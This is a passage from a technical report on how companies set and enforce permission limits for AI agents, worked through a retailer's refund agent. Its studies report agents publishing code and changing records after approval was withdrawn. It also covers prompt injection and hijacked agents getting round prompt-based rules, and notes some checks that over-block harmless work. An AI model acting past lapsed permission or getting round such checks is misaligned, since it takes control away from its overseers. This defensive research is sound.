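The refund agent also works overnight, when there is no clerk whose rights could limit it. Microsoft distinguishes attended agents, which act with a user's delegated permissions, from unattended ones, whose access depends entirely on their own roles and other policies. For an unattended agent, U drops out of the formula, so in the Irish example the largest refund the agent can pay rises from €100 with a clerk to €200 without one.

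The retailer can avoid this by writing a lower grant for unattended runs, say €50, or by using the customer service department's limit instead of the clerk's. It must also decide how to handle rules that require asking a person. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, a rule that would ask the user counts as a denial when no user is present, according to Google's *Policy engine*. This default is safe, but a customer who asks for €80 at midnight would be refused unless the retailer built a queue to hold such requests until morning.

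Because the agent's own grant is now the main limit on what it can do, each agent needs a separate one. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share an identity, so a permission granted to one applies to all of them. Publishing an agent gives it its own identity, but its roles don't carry over and an administrator has to assign them again. Microsoft reduces some of this work with blueprints, which are templates for a kind of agent. An administrator can grant permissions once to the blueprint, and every agent made from it inherits them. This helps a company with twenty copies of the refund agent more than it helps a company adding its first invoice agent, which would need its own blueprint.

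### Company, project and user settings

More than one party usually writes rules for the same agent. The company sets some, a project team adds others, and the employee using the agent may add more. These rules can conflict, and coding agents differ in how they resolve the conflicts.

Anthropic's Claude Code ranks a company's managed settings first, followed by command-line options, an individual's settings for one project, the project's shared settings and the user's general settings. An ordinary setting takes its value from the highest-ranked layer that defines it, but permission rules from different layers all apply together. An unofficial guide, Claude CLI Mastery's *Permission Deep Dive*, gives the order of evaluation as deny, then ask, then allow. If the project's shared settings forbid a dangerous delete command, an employee can't allow it in their own settings.

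But merging combines permissions as well as prohibitions. If the project allows the agent to run tests and an employee allows it to install software, the agent can do both. A company can prevent this with a managed setting that, according to Anthropic, makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user, project and local files.

Gemini CLI ranks rules in five tiers, from built-in defaults at the bottom to administrators' policies at the top, and applies the rule with the highest priority. If an employee forbids the agent to send email but an administrator allows it, the administrator's rule applies and the agent can send it. Under the intersection formula, the employee's denial would still block the email.

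A layer can also have no effect. Google warns that this is currently true of Gemini CLI's workspace tier, where a project team would put its rules. A ban written there would not be enforced even if the file were correct, so the retailer should test each layer with a request it ought to block.

When several agents share a permission model, the safest convention is that lower layers may narrow the company's limits but never widen them. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a simple company-wide scheme. Administrators set each tool to always allow, always ask or always deny, and the setting applies across GitLab's chat, editor extensions and automated flows. GitLab hides denied tools from the agent. It sorts tools into those that read, write and delete, which is quick to understand but very coarse for payments, since a £5 refund and a £5,000 refund are both writes.

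### Describing one refund precisely

Narrow limits only work if an agent specifies exactly what it is requesting. The refund agent's access token carries these details in its `authorization_details` field. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines that field, and its main example is a bank transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. A refund request could similarly include the order, the amount and the card. If no user is present to consent, the authorization server checks the request against a policy for the client.

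These requests need careful wording because a description covers every combination of the values it lists. If an agent lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "orders" and "refunds" in one description, it is requesting permission to change orders as well as read them. An agent that should only read orders and create refunds has to send two descriptions.

A bigger difficulty for a shared model is that the standard has no general way to tell whether one description asks for more than another. As Lodderstedt and colleagues explain, "write" may include "read" in one system but not in another. An intersection depends on this comparison, so somebody must define it for each type of request. The rules for comparing refunds won't automatically work for supplier payments. Agents also have no standard way to look up what a description must contain. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*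 (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes one, along with error messages that help the client correct an incomplete request.

The policy enforcement point also has to put the question to the policy decision point in terms that it understands. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* explains that an enforcement point built for one policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent, does not work with a decision point that uses the older XACML standard. AuthZEN is the OpenID Foundation's attempt to give them a common message format. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, published the final version in January. A request for an €80 refund in the Irish shop could look like this:

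```
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent", "id": "refund-agent",
    "properties": { "acting_for": "clerk-17" }
  },
  "action": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "properties": { "amount": 80, "currency": "EUR" }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "90217" },
  "context": { "task": "case-3307" }
}
```

The decision point returns true or false. Gazitt and colleagues leave the policy language to each vendor, so the retailer could change its policy engine without rewriting the enforcement code in every agent. But the standard doesn't specify property names. Many decision points store no data and need the enforcement point to send every relevant fact, so policy writers and harness developers must agree on what "acting_for" means and who supplies it.

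AuthZEN allows only two answers, true or false, so it also has no standard way to express "ask". A decision point can return false and add an instruction to get a manager's approval, but each implementation decides how to write that instruction, so two products could both follow the standard and still be unable to process each other's approval requests. Returning true with a condition attached would be riskier, because an enforcement point that overlooked the condition would allow the action without approval.

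Governments are among the early users. Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* adapts the standard for the Dutch public sector. *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026), an August draft, would have authorization servers use the same interface when deciding whether to issue a token. The retailer could then apply one policy to both the refund agent's token and each payment the agent requests.

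### When permission lapses before the money moves

A correct decision can go out of date. Suppose the clerk approves the €80 refund at 10:02 and a supervisor withdraws the approval at 10:03, while the agent is still preparing the payment. If no component checks again, the payment goes out at 10:04. A short-lived token doesn't prevent this if it is still valid at 10:04.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about now-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five cases, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the product ran the new version. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. Thirteen of the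 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the set is better evidence of how approvals fail than of how often they fail.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, which checks permission in the same indivisible step that makes the change. For the €80 refund, the payment system would confirm that:

- the clerk's approval still stands
- the order record is the same version the clerk approved
- any step that had to come first, such as a warehouse inspection, has finished
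- the amount, order and card match the approval
- nobody has cancelled this run of the agent

All of these facts must belong to the same approval. Suppose one clerk approves the refund, and then the order record changes to show that the courier has already compensated the customer. A second clerk approves the refund on the new record but then withdraws the approval. A system that checked each fact separately would find that the first clerk's approval is still live and that the second clerk's approval matches the current record. It would pay the refund, although neither approval meets both conditions.

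If approvals and payments are handled by different services, the payment system can't lock the approval while it records the payment. The approval service instead issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for that exact payment. A supervisor who withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued may be too late to stop the payment, so a short expiry time matters here too.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether models would notice on their own that permission had lapsed. The study gave five models 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. In some runs the agent received no signal of this, in others it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorized change.

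| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT regularly used the status tool. The first column is a harsher test than it looks, because in more than half of those runs the agent had no way to discover the change.

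A better model cannot fix every case either. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, pauses for approval and then executes the approved action without giving the model another turn. When the facts changed during that pause, LangChain applied all 28 affected writes without valid permission. Santos-Grueiro's added check refused all 28 in matching runs.

No unauthorized change got past the commit-time check in any experiment. The scoring used the same rules as the check, so this result confirms that the software enforces its policy, but not that the policy is right. The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. In practice, unnecessary refusals are likely to be a bigger problem than the delay. When sixteen workers tried to change one record at the same time, one succeeded and fifteen had to start again. Requiring the whole record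 to match also blocked valid changes after an update to a field the agent had never read. At the retailer, for example, a customer's new phone number could hold up a refund.

Two papers deal with how much a single approval covers. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) separates approval of a tool call from approval of a consequence that the call doesn't mention, such as a refund triggered by cancelling an order, and requires both. One approval can also take effect several times if an agent retries or restarts after a crash, because each attempt may receive a new single-use token. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a permanent count, outside the model's prompt, of how often the system has used each approval.

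The opposite failure is not completing an action that somebody approved. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for both failures in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They gave three models 100 retail cases each, once with the action approved and once with it rejected. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones.

The software around the models did worse. In 336 of 672 tests, the CrewAI framework recorded an approval after a pause but failed to resume the approved step. With its scheduling repaired, it completed all 672. In Agno, another framework, Deng and colleagues approved a bank transfer on condition that the account kept a reserve. A different payment then broke the condition, but Agno still made the transfer in all four tests with each model. They also compared 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, all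 that they could compare. Four went ahead after a person chose "Reject", and three of those never checked the answer.

Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to cause trouble, so their rates don't predict how often a typical company would see these faults. But a retailer with perfect permission rules could still have them, because they occur in the code that runs between the decision and the payment.

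### What permissions cannot judge

A reader who commented on NIST's August post argued that identity and access systems cannot simply be extended to agents: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The reader is right that permissions don't control how an agent uses them. Within its €100 limit, the refund agent can pay €100 for a €10 scratch or refuse to pay a customer who is owed money.

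Finer rules can prevent some of these mistakes. The retailer could cap each refund at the price of the item, or require the courier's scan before paying. But a permission rule cannot settle whether the kettle in a photograph broke in the van or the customer dropped it. The retailer uses an agent because that question takes judgement, and a rule exact enough to permit only the right refund would leave the agent with nothing to decide.

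Permissions can still limit the damage from bad judgement. If the retailer opens 400 refund tasks in a night and allows at most €50 in total on each, the agent can lose no more than €20,000, even if it gets every case wrong or a fraudster controls it. A nightly limit of €3,000 would lower this maximum but would stop valid refunds on a busy night. Harm that can't be measured in money is harder to cap. An agent that may read orders and write to customers can send one customer's address to another without exceeding either permission.

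An agent can also do a task correctly without having permission to do it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and published the results after the owner had withdrawn approval to publish. Without a permission check, all 12 unauthorized publications went through, and all the code passed its tests. A standard benchmark can miss this problem. The official scorer for τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, gave full marks to 12 runs in which four models changed a customer's records after permission had lapsed, because it checks only the final state of the database. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorization alongside task success. For the refund agent, that means recording whether each refund was correct and, separately, whether the agent had permission to pay it.

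## What is a reusable boundary definition, and how is one written?

A boundary definition is a single file that sets out an agent's limits, such as how large a refund it may issue without approval and which actions it may never take. The agent's owner can read the file, and a policy decision point can apply most of its lines. Somebody has to decide these limits before a permission model can check a refund. At the retailer, they may otherwise be spread across a finance policy, a developer's code and the memory of the head of customer service.

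### The refund agent's boundary

A boundary definition for UK refunds could read:

```
BOUNDARY    refund-agent, version 1.3.0
OWNER       Head of customer service
VALID       7 December 2026 to 31 March 2027
PURPOSE     Assess refund requests on UK orders and pay valid ones

TOOLS       read_order, read_tracking, create_refund, send_reply
DATA        The order in the current task, and the customer's
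            messages and photographs about it

ALLOW       Reading the data above and replying to the customer
            A refund, if all of these hold:
            - refunds on this order total £50 or less
            - the courier delivered it within the last 30 days
            - the agent has made no more than 60 refunds this hour
            - the agent's refunds today total £3,000 or less

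ASK         A customer service supervisor, if a refund fails
            an ALLOW condition but breaks no DENY rule

DENY        - refunds to anything except the card that paid
            - refunds above the price paid
            - changes to this file
            - any tool or data not listed above

EXCEPTIONS  None
```

The first refund condition applies to the running total for the whole order. A hijacked agent issuing sixty £50 refunds an hour could pay out £72,000 in a day, but the daily limit stops it at £3,000. Refunds beyond that go to the supervisor, so in a genuine rush of complaints, customers wait instead of being refused.

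The boundary expires three months before the agent's entry in the register, so the owner has to review the limits while the agent is still in use. If nobody renews the boundary, the policy decision point starts denying every refund on 1 April.

The purpose line, like the one in the register, is for reviewers, because no program can reliably test whether an action helps to "assess refund requests". A program can check the payment rules by comparing numbers, dates and card references, as long as these come from systems the agent can't influence.

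This boundary doesn't cover replies, so the agent may write anything to the customer, including a promise of a free toaster. Code can search a reply for card numbers, but it can't easily judge whether a sentence amounts to a promise. The policy engine in *Sapien* (2026) has a model draft rules for each task and instructs it to prefer checks that code can decide, using an AI check for the rest. An AI check would suit the toaster promise, although a prompt injection might mislead the check as well as the agent.

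### From refunds to invoices

The finance department could copy this file and edit it, but then nobody could tell which differences were deliberate. A common template makes them visible. It has blanks for each deployment to fill in, limits on what may go in them, and some rules that no deployment may loosen. The invoice agent's boundary could come from it like this:

| Part | Common template | Invoice agent | Status |
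|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and expiry | Required, with a term of six months at most | Finance operations manager, 31 January 2027 | Changed, but may not be blank |
| Recipient | An account on record for this transaction | The supplier's account on file | Changed |
| Evidence | A matching record that the agent can't edit | Purchase order and delivery note | Changed |
| Payment without approval | A limit of £1,000 or less | £400 | Changed, but may not exceed £1,000 |
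| Payments per hour | 60 at most | 20 | Tightened |
| Unlisted tools and data | Deny | Deny | Inherited, may not be loosened |
| Changes to its own boundary | Deny | Deny | Inherited, may not be loosened |
| New bank details | No rule | Ask if they changed in the last 30 days | Added |

The refund agent fits the same template. The recipient is the customer's card, and the evidence is the order and the courier scan. This agent doesn't need the last rule, which protects against fraudsters who pose as a supplier and send new bank details.

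A program can compare each boundary with the template before release and reject any that sets a £1,500 limit or leaves out a locked rule. Manufacturers use a similar method to derive a range of products from one design. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) describes a schema by Alsegier that applies this method to agents and checks whether each variant is valid.

### Which formats can a machine enforce?

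Published formats for boundary definitions range from documents that people sign to rules that a program runs. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The profile has seven sections, which cover identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, evaluation evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. Each profile authorises one agent for one workflow, so the same agent needs another profile for a different job. The authority section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also lists actions with serious consequences, whether each is reversible and who must approve it.

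An ACAP is a record for people to read. The World Economic Forum says it should evolve into a format that machines can enforce, and reports no test of the current format. But the controls section is incomplete until every limit has a technical enforcement point, which is a useful rule for connecting the document to the software. If the retailer wrote "no refunds above £50 without approval", it would also have to name the component that blocks unapproved refunds above that amount.

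*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that both people and programs can read. Each rule names an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. A validator checks that the file has all ten required sections, that its dates are in order and that the evidence its rules require is on the list of things to log. The paper tests the format mainly by showing that example cards for banking, clinical triage and military planning pass this validator.

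A valid card can still have gaps. In the banking example, one rule allows low-risk payments of up to £2,000 to existing payees, and another requires escalation when a payment to a new payee is £1,000 or more. An otherwise low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee matches neither of these rules, nor the refusal rule. The paper prints only some of the card's rules, so another rule may cover this case, but none of the validation checks the paper describes would find such a gap.

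A policy engine could apply these rules, but Mavračić leaves translating them into established policy languages to future work. Mavračić also suggests that an agent could read its own card and check itself. That might help the agent plan, but an agent under a fraudster's control could ignore the card.

AgentSpec is a language for rules that a program applies while the agent runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and a response. The retailer's approval rule could look like this:

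```
rule @ask_large_refund
trigger create_refund
check
  order_refunds_above(50)
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund, the software runs the check and pauses to ask a person if refunds on the order would exceed £50. A developer has to write the function behind `order_refunds_above`. The rule has no field for an owner, version or expiry date. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so the retailer would need a catch-all rule to deny unlisted tools.

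AgentSpec has the most direct test of enforcement among these formats. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for 25 kinds of risky code and gave an agent 750 risky instructions. The rules caught 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run (79%), or 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 to be harmless and let them run. In a separate test with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Evaluating the checks took less than three milliseconds on average.

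AgentSpec did worse when a violation depended on several steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it against their own system, VIGIL, on 152 recorded runs, many of which broke rules such as "validate this file before using it". AgentSpec caught 34 of the 72 violations, and VIGIL caught 69. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec caught 97% and 93%. Part of the difference may come from how Li, Chen and colleagues set up AgentSpec, because its design lets a check examine the agent's earlier steps.

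The retailer can avoid some of this difficulty with a commit-time check. The check can look up whether a required step, such as a warehouse inspection, took place, so it doesn't need to reconstruct what the agent did earlier.

Another approach is to manage agent definitions as versioned configuration. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, treats them like software packages. Each definition has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its content, and installation stops if the content no longer matches the hash. Each agent also belongs to one of five permission tiers. If a read-only agent's definition includes a tool for running commands, the system rejects the definition before the agent starts.

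The system translates one definition into the formats of seven coding products, but enforcement varies. According to Madatha, Claude Code rejects tools outside the agent's list, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro have little or no enforcement of this kind. In tests, the system caught all 45 violations that Madatha planted. Madatha acknowledges that these tests confirm only that each check works as written and don't measure the system's value in real use.

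The formats also differ in which parts of the retailer's boundary they can hold:

| Part | ACAP | Policy Cards | AgentSpec | Madatha's control plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Version | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| End date | Review schedule | Optional | No | Not described |
| Limit on amount | In words | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Condition for asking | In words | Yes | Yes | Between stages of work |
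| Applied by | People | A policy engine, once connected | A program, before each action | A program, mainly at installation |

The retailer will probably need to combine them. It could keep a structured file like a Policy Card as the master copy and generate the runtime rules from it. If managers sign one document while developers maintain the rules separately, the two are likely to stop matching.

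### Changing a limit safely

Suppose the retailer wants to raise the £50 limit to £75 for Christmas. It is safer to publish the change as version 1.4.0, leave version 1.3.0 unchanged and record the version number with every decision. Editing the live file would be quicker, but an investigator in March might not be able to tell which limit applied on 20 December.

Quessadda-Vial builds ACM, a model for managing agent configurations, on the same principle. Any change to a prompt, tool or policy creates a new revision, which nobody can edit. Each revision moves through these states in order: draft, validated, approved, released, deprecated and archived. A release baseline lists the exact revisions that went live together, so the retailer can reconstruct the whole configuration later.

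The baseline matters because a boundary can become wrong even if nobody changes it. Suppose the file stores the limit as 5,000, meaning pence, and the payments team changes the refund tool to use pounds. The agent can now pay £5,000 without approval. If the retailer has recorded in ACM that the boundary depends on the tool, changing the tool marks the boundary as affected. The retailer can also make the boundary ineligible for use until somebody reassesses it.

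Quessadda-Vial tried ACM on configurations from LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and reports that it preserved the information these governance checks need. This supports using ACM for record-keeping, but ACM doesn't intercept payments, so the retailer would still need an enforcement point.

The change also needs approval, which the World Economic Forum assigns to two people, the owner of the deployment and a separate owner of the risk. Increasing an agent's authority requires new evidence as well as new approvals. New tools, incidents and changes of context also trigger a new review, even if the limits stay the same.

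Reviewers need to see the exact change, because a summary can hide it. Madatha's system measures drift in an agent's instructions by the share of distinct words that two versions have in common, and rates 80% or more as low risk. In a file of a hundred distinct words, changing £50 to either £75 or £7,500 would give the same score of about 98%.

Before release, the retailer can run last month's refund requests through both versions. If nothing else has changed, the £75 limit should affect only orders with total refunds between £50.01 and £75. If the new version also allows a refund to a different card, the edit has broken something else.

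Past requests may not include the cases that matter most. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool use, recommends several further tests:

- **Rule coverage:** at least one test should trigger every rule. The rule against refunding a different card may never have come up last month.
- **Mutation:** testers deliberately damage a rule to see whether the tests notice. If they change "£75 or less" to "less than £75", only a test at exactly £75 will fail.
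- **Independent scenarios:** somebody who didn't write the rules makes up cases. At the retailer, this could be a fraud investigator.
- **Safety invariants:** a formal check covers properties that must always hold, such as refunds on an order never exceeding the price paid.

Passing these tests does not prove that the policy is complete, as *ToolGuardian* acknowledges. According to *PolicyBank* (2026), enforcement systems generally assume that the policy is complete, so they enforce its mistakes. Li and colleagues checked 216 runs of published agent skills, which are packaged instructions and tools for particular tasks, and confirmed 34 violations. Some came from agents ignoring a rule, but others came from the instructions themselves. For instance, an NVIDIA workflow set no limit on retries, so an agent could keep resubmitting expensive computing jobs.

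Most public projects seem to be far from this level of care. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files on GitHub and found that 58% had never changed after their first version and fewer than 1% declared any permissions. The files had a median age of only four months, which partly explains the lack of revisions. The permission count relied on a fragile search that Madatha calls indicative.

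The same study's main finding, that agent configurations spread by copying, has weaker support than its summary suggests. The study reports that 10.1% of 30,581 files were exact duplicates across projects, but about 80% of the 30,581 were instructions for building and testing software and had nothing to do with agents.

### When a rule moves to a different job

A rule that works for one agent can be harmful when reused for another. If finance copied the refund agent's £50 limit, nearly every invoice might need approval. If the retailer raised the shared limit to £400 to suit finance, the refund agent could refund an espresso machine without approval. The refund agent's 30-day rule would also fail in finance, because many invoices fall due 30 days after delivery.

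Rules that are too strict can block a lot of legitimate work. In tests by Li and colleagues, Progent, a system that turns policies into lists of permitted tool calls, wrongly blocked 47 of 80 harmless runs. The written policies rarely named every safe command or file, so the lists left many of them out.

Vague terms are harder to reuse than numbers. In the rule "Never send sensitive data outside the company", "sensitive data" can mean different things in different departments. In customer service, it might mean home addresses and card details. In finance, it might mean negotiated prices and suppliers' bank details, but the invoice agent has to send those bank details to the bank to pay them. A definition that covers all of this data would stop the invoice agent from working, and one based on customer data would leave the negotiated prices unprotected.

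This problem remains when a model writes the rules. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87% of risky code in new cases. Some failures came from rules that protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. o1 also turned a vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that cause unsafe results into a ban on all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. In VIGIL, a model translated a restriction on bulk calendar changes but left out the word "bulk", so the system flagged a harmless change to one event.

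Newer translation systems may be more thorough. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had one model draft rules from prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents while a critic checked them. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the source text than earlier hand-coded ones. But better coverage can't settle what a department meant by "sensitive". People still write most of the rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent security tools, found four research papers but no production system in which a model writes the policy and a person reviews it.

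One remedy is to replace vague words and fixed numbers with typed parameters, which are blanks that accept only a certain kind of value. The template could contain:

```
approval_limit      an amount in pounds, from 0 to 1,000
restricted_fields   a list of named database fields
permitted_outlets   for each restricted field, who may receive it
```

Finance could then list suppliers' bank details as restricted and the retailer's bank as a permitted outlet, while customer service could list home addresses as restricted and the courier as a permitted outlet. AgentSpec has a simple form of this, in which another deployment can reuse a check such as `front_vehicle_closer_than(10)` with a different distance.

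Types prevent some mistakes but not bad choices. The template would reject an approval limit in euros or a restricted field called "anything private". It would accept a £1,000 limit for the refund agent even if that were far too high, so someone who knows the job still has to choose the value.

Another remedy is to let departments tighten the shared rules but never loosen them, the same convention that keeps permission layers safe to combine. The template has to specify which direction is tighter for each rule, because a lower payment limit is stricter, but so is a longer period for keeping logs.

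This convention also depends on where the company sets the common limit. If finance needs to pay a regular £4,000 invoice without approval, the limit must be at least £4,000, which does little to restrain refunds. Separate templates for customer refunds and supplier payments would work better, with a short set of company-wide rules above both. Tightening can also have side effects. If customer service stops the agent from reading earlier orders, that protects privacy but may hide a customer's history of false claims.

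Some cases need a temporary exception. Suppose the maker of a £65 kettle recalls it, and the retailer wants to refund every buyer without sending each case to a supervisor. The file could record:

```
EXCEPTION   Refunds of up to £65 for the recalled kettle only
REASON      Manufacturer's safety recall
APPROVED    Head of customer service and head of risk
VALID       14 days
```

Policy Cards require an approver, a reason and a time limit for every exception. The exception in Mavračić's clinical example lasts twelve hours and also requires evidence that two people approved it and a reference for a follow-up call. The time limit matters most when the exception is easy to forget, since without one the refund agent would keep using the recall limit long after the recall ended.

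The person who approves an exception should have authority over the rule it relaxes. If the finance team could exempt itself from a company-wide ban, the ban would mean very little. Each exception also takes time to review, which reduces the time saved by sharing rules. If finance renews the same exception every month, the retailer should probably change the template.

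## Where should the shared rules be enforced?

A boundary definition that caps refunds at £50 protects the retailer only if a policy enforcement point can stop a larger payment. The enforcement point can sit inside the agent's program, in front of its tools, in the operating system or in the payment system. Enforcement points in all four places can use the same rules, but they have access to different information and fail in different ways.

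### Why a prompt is a weak place for a rule

The easiest option is to write "never refund more than £50" in the agent's prompt, which needs no new software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 5 of 14 production policy layers depend on the model obeying instructions like this. Ordinary users often have no alternative, because a developer or administrator usually has to write the rules that code enforces.

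But prompt injection can undo a rule like this, because the model that applies the rule also reads the fraudster's complaint, as *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out.

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones. More than one in four of the adversarial prompts succeeded against a model protected only by safety instructions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 proposed operations five times. The models let through 78% of the openly dangerous operations and 95% of the disguised ones. One model took the words "please execute this" as approval. Even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable, five runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

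These figures probably overstate the danger when a person is available to answer. Jing counts a model that asks for confirmation as having gone ahead, assuming that an agent working alone might answer its own question. But the inconsistency alone makes a prompt unsuitable for enforcing a payment limit.

The alternative is to let the model propose actions and have other software decide whether to carry them out. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that runs an agent) that works this way. It checks every proposed tool call, then allows it, denies it or asks for confirmation. It applies bans on unsafe actions first, then restrictions on the current run, then the host application's rules. It also refuses malformed calls and calls to unknown tools. However, in the published procedure, a valid call that matches no rule goes ahead unless the tool itself requires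 confirmation, so the retailer would need a catch-all rule, as with AgentSpec.

Telling the refund agent about the £50 limit is still worthwhile. The agent can then tell a customer that a supervisor will look at the request, instead of promising £380 and failing to pay it.

### Four places for the check

A library is code that developers add to the agent's program, where it runs just before each tool call. It reads the tool's name and all the arguments, so it can compare £380 with £50. It can't monitor what the tool does after it starts, and it doesn't cover agents whose developers haven't installed it.

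A gateway is a separate service between the harness and the tools. The retailer can set it up once for both of its agents, changing little in their code beyond where they send requests. The main trade-off, described in *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), is that a gateway can inspect the full content of a request only if the request passes through it, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, can detect nearly every action but not its content.

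Checks in the operating system often take the form of a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network connections available to the agent. According to *ActPlane* (2026), these checks can catch effects that tool-level checks miss, but they control access to resources rather than what the agent does with them. A sandbox can stop the refund agent from connecting to payroll, but it can't distinguish a £38 refund from a £380 one because both go through the same payment system. Its error messages are often unclear, so an agent may not be able to tell whether a rule blocked it or the connection failed.

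The payment system can also check refunds itself, whether they come from an agent, a clerk or an old script. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* proposes a similar approach, with a control point between the agent's tools and the system that holds the data. The data's owner sets the maximum permissions there, and each agent's own policy can only narrow them. The commit-time check that Santos-Grueiro tested has to run in the target system, because it must happen in the same step as the payment. But a check in the payment system doesn't cover the emails the agent sends, and the retailer can't add one to a system it doesn't own, such as a courier's.

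| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Delay and work | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | Tool names and arguments | A tool's effects after it starts | Short delay; developers install it in each agent | Usually affects one agent |
| Gateway in front of tools | Full requests sent through it | Anything sent another way | An extra network step; one setup for many agents | Blocks or stops checking every agent behind it |
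| Operating system or sandbox | Files, programs and connections | Refund amounts and reasons | Delay varies; someone must write rules in advance for each environment | The agent should not start without it |
| Target system | All requests to that system, and its current records | The agent's actions elsewhere | Short delay if the check is built in; separate work for every system | If the whole system is down, it makes no payments either |

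In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) measured some of these delays in Oathpost, a governance system that Shaw built. The median decision took 39.5 milliseconds through a library, 43.9 through a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call, 54.7 through a proxy that checks web traffic, and 91.8 through an MCP gateway. All the tests ran on one laptop. The gateway was about a twentieth of a second slower than the library, which a customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice.

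The delay matters more when a system runs checks very often. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a production gateway for model traffic, where a single response can arrive in thousands of pieces. Its builders kept the processing of each piece inside the gateway to avoid a network round trip every time.

A policy used in several places may also not mean the same thing in each. Shaw sent test cases through all four of Oathpost's checkpoints and compared the results with the library's. In 1,865 comparisons, the decisions and reasons were identical. But many cases never reached that comparison. The gateway couldn't carry 1,195 of 1,540 cases. The setup of the test adapters accounted for 878 of these, but not the other 317. A rule only works at a checkpoint that receives the facts the rule needs. Before the retailer moves its refund rules to a gateway, it should confirm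 for each rule that the gateway, or the decision point behind it, can look up the original card and the price paid.

### Microsoft's toolkit and the AgentKernel objection

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as open-source software in April 2026, is a prominent example of the in-process library. Its policy engine checks each action before the agent carries it out. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents the toolkit as easy to adopt because it connects to extension points that frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI already provide, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. They can also install its packages separately, so the retailer could start with the policy engine and add the identity package when its agents begin working together.

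The engine evaluates a rule in under a tenth of a millisecond. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that this is the total overhead only for a single agent in a single process, and that messages between agents on a network take 5 to 50 milliseconds. Oathpost's library is far slower, probably in part because it calls a separate decision service that runs two policy engines and writes an audit record before it answers. A library with its own copy of the rules avoids that call, but someone has to keep all the copies up to date.

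*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects that this design puts the agent and its rules inside one trust boundary, so an attacker who gains control of code in their shared process could also interfere with the checks. The paper proposes moving the rules into a separate security layer that controls the agent's only routes to its model, tools and stored data. This layer would first judge whether an action fits the agent's permissions and purpose. It would then turn that judgment into a list of permitted files and connections, which the operating system would enforce from the moment the tool starts. This would combine the two kinds of check, because tool-level checks don't cover what a tool does once it runs, and the operating system has no information about the purpose of an action.

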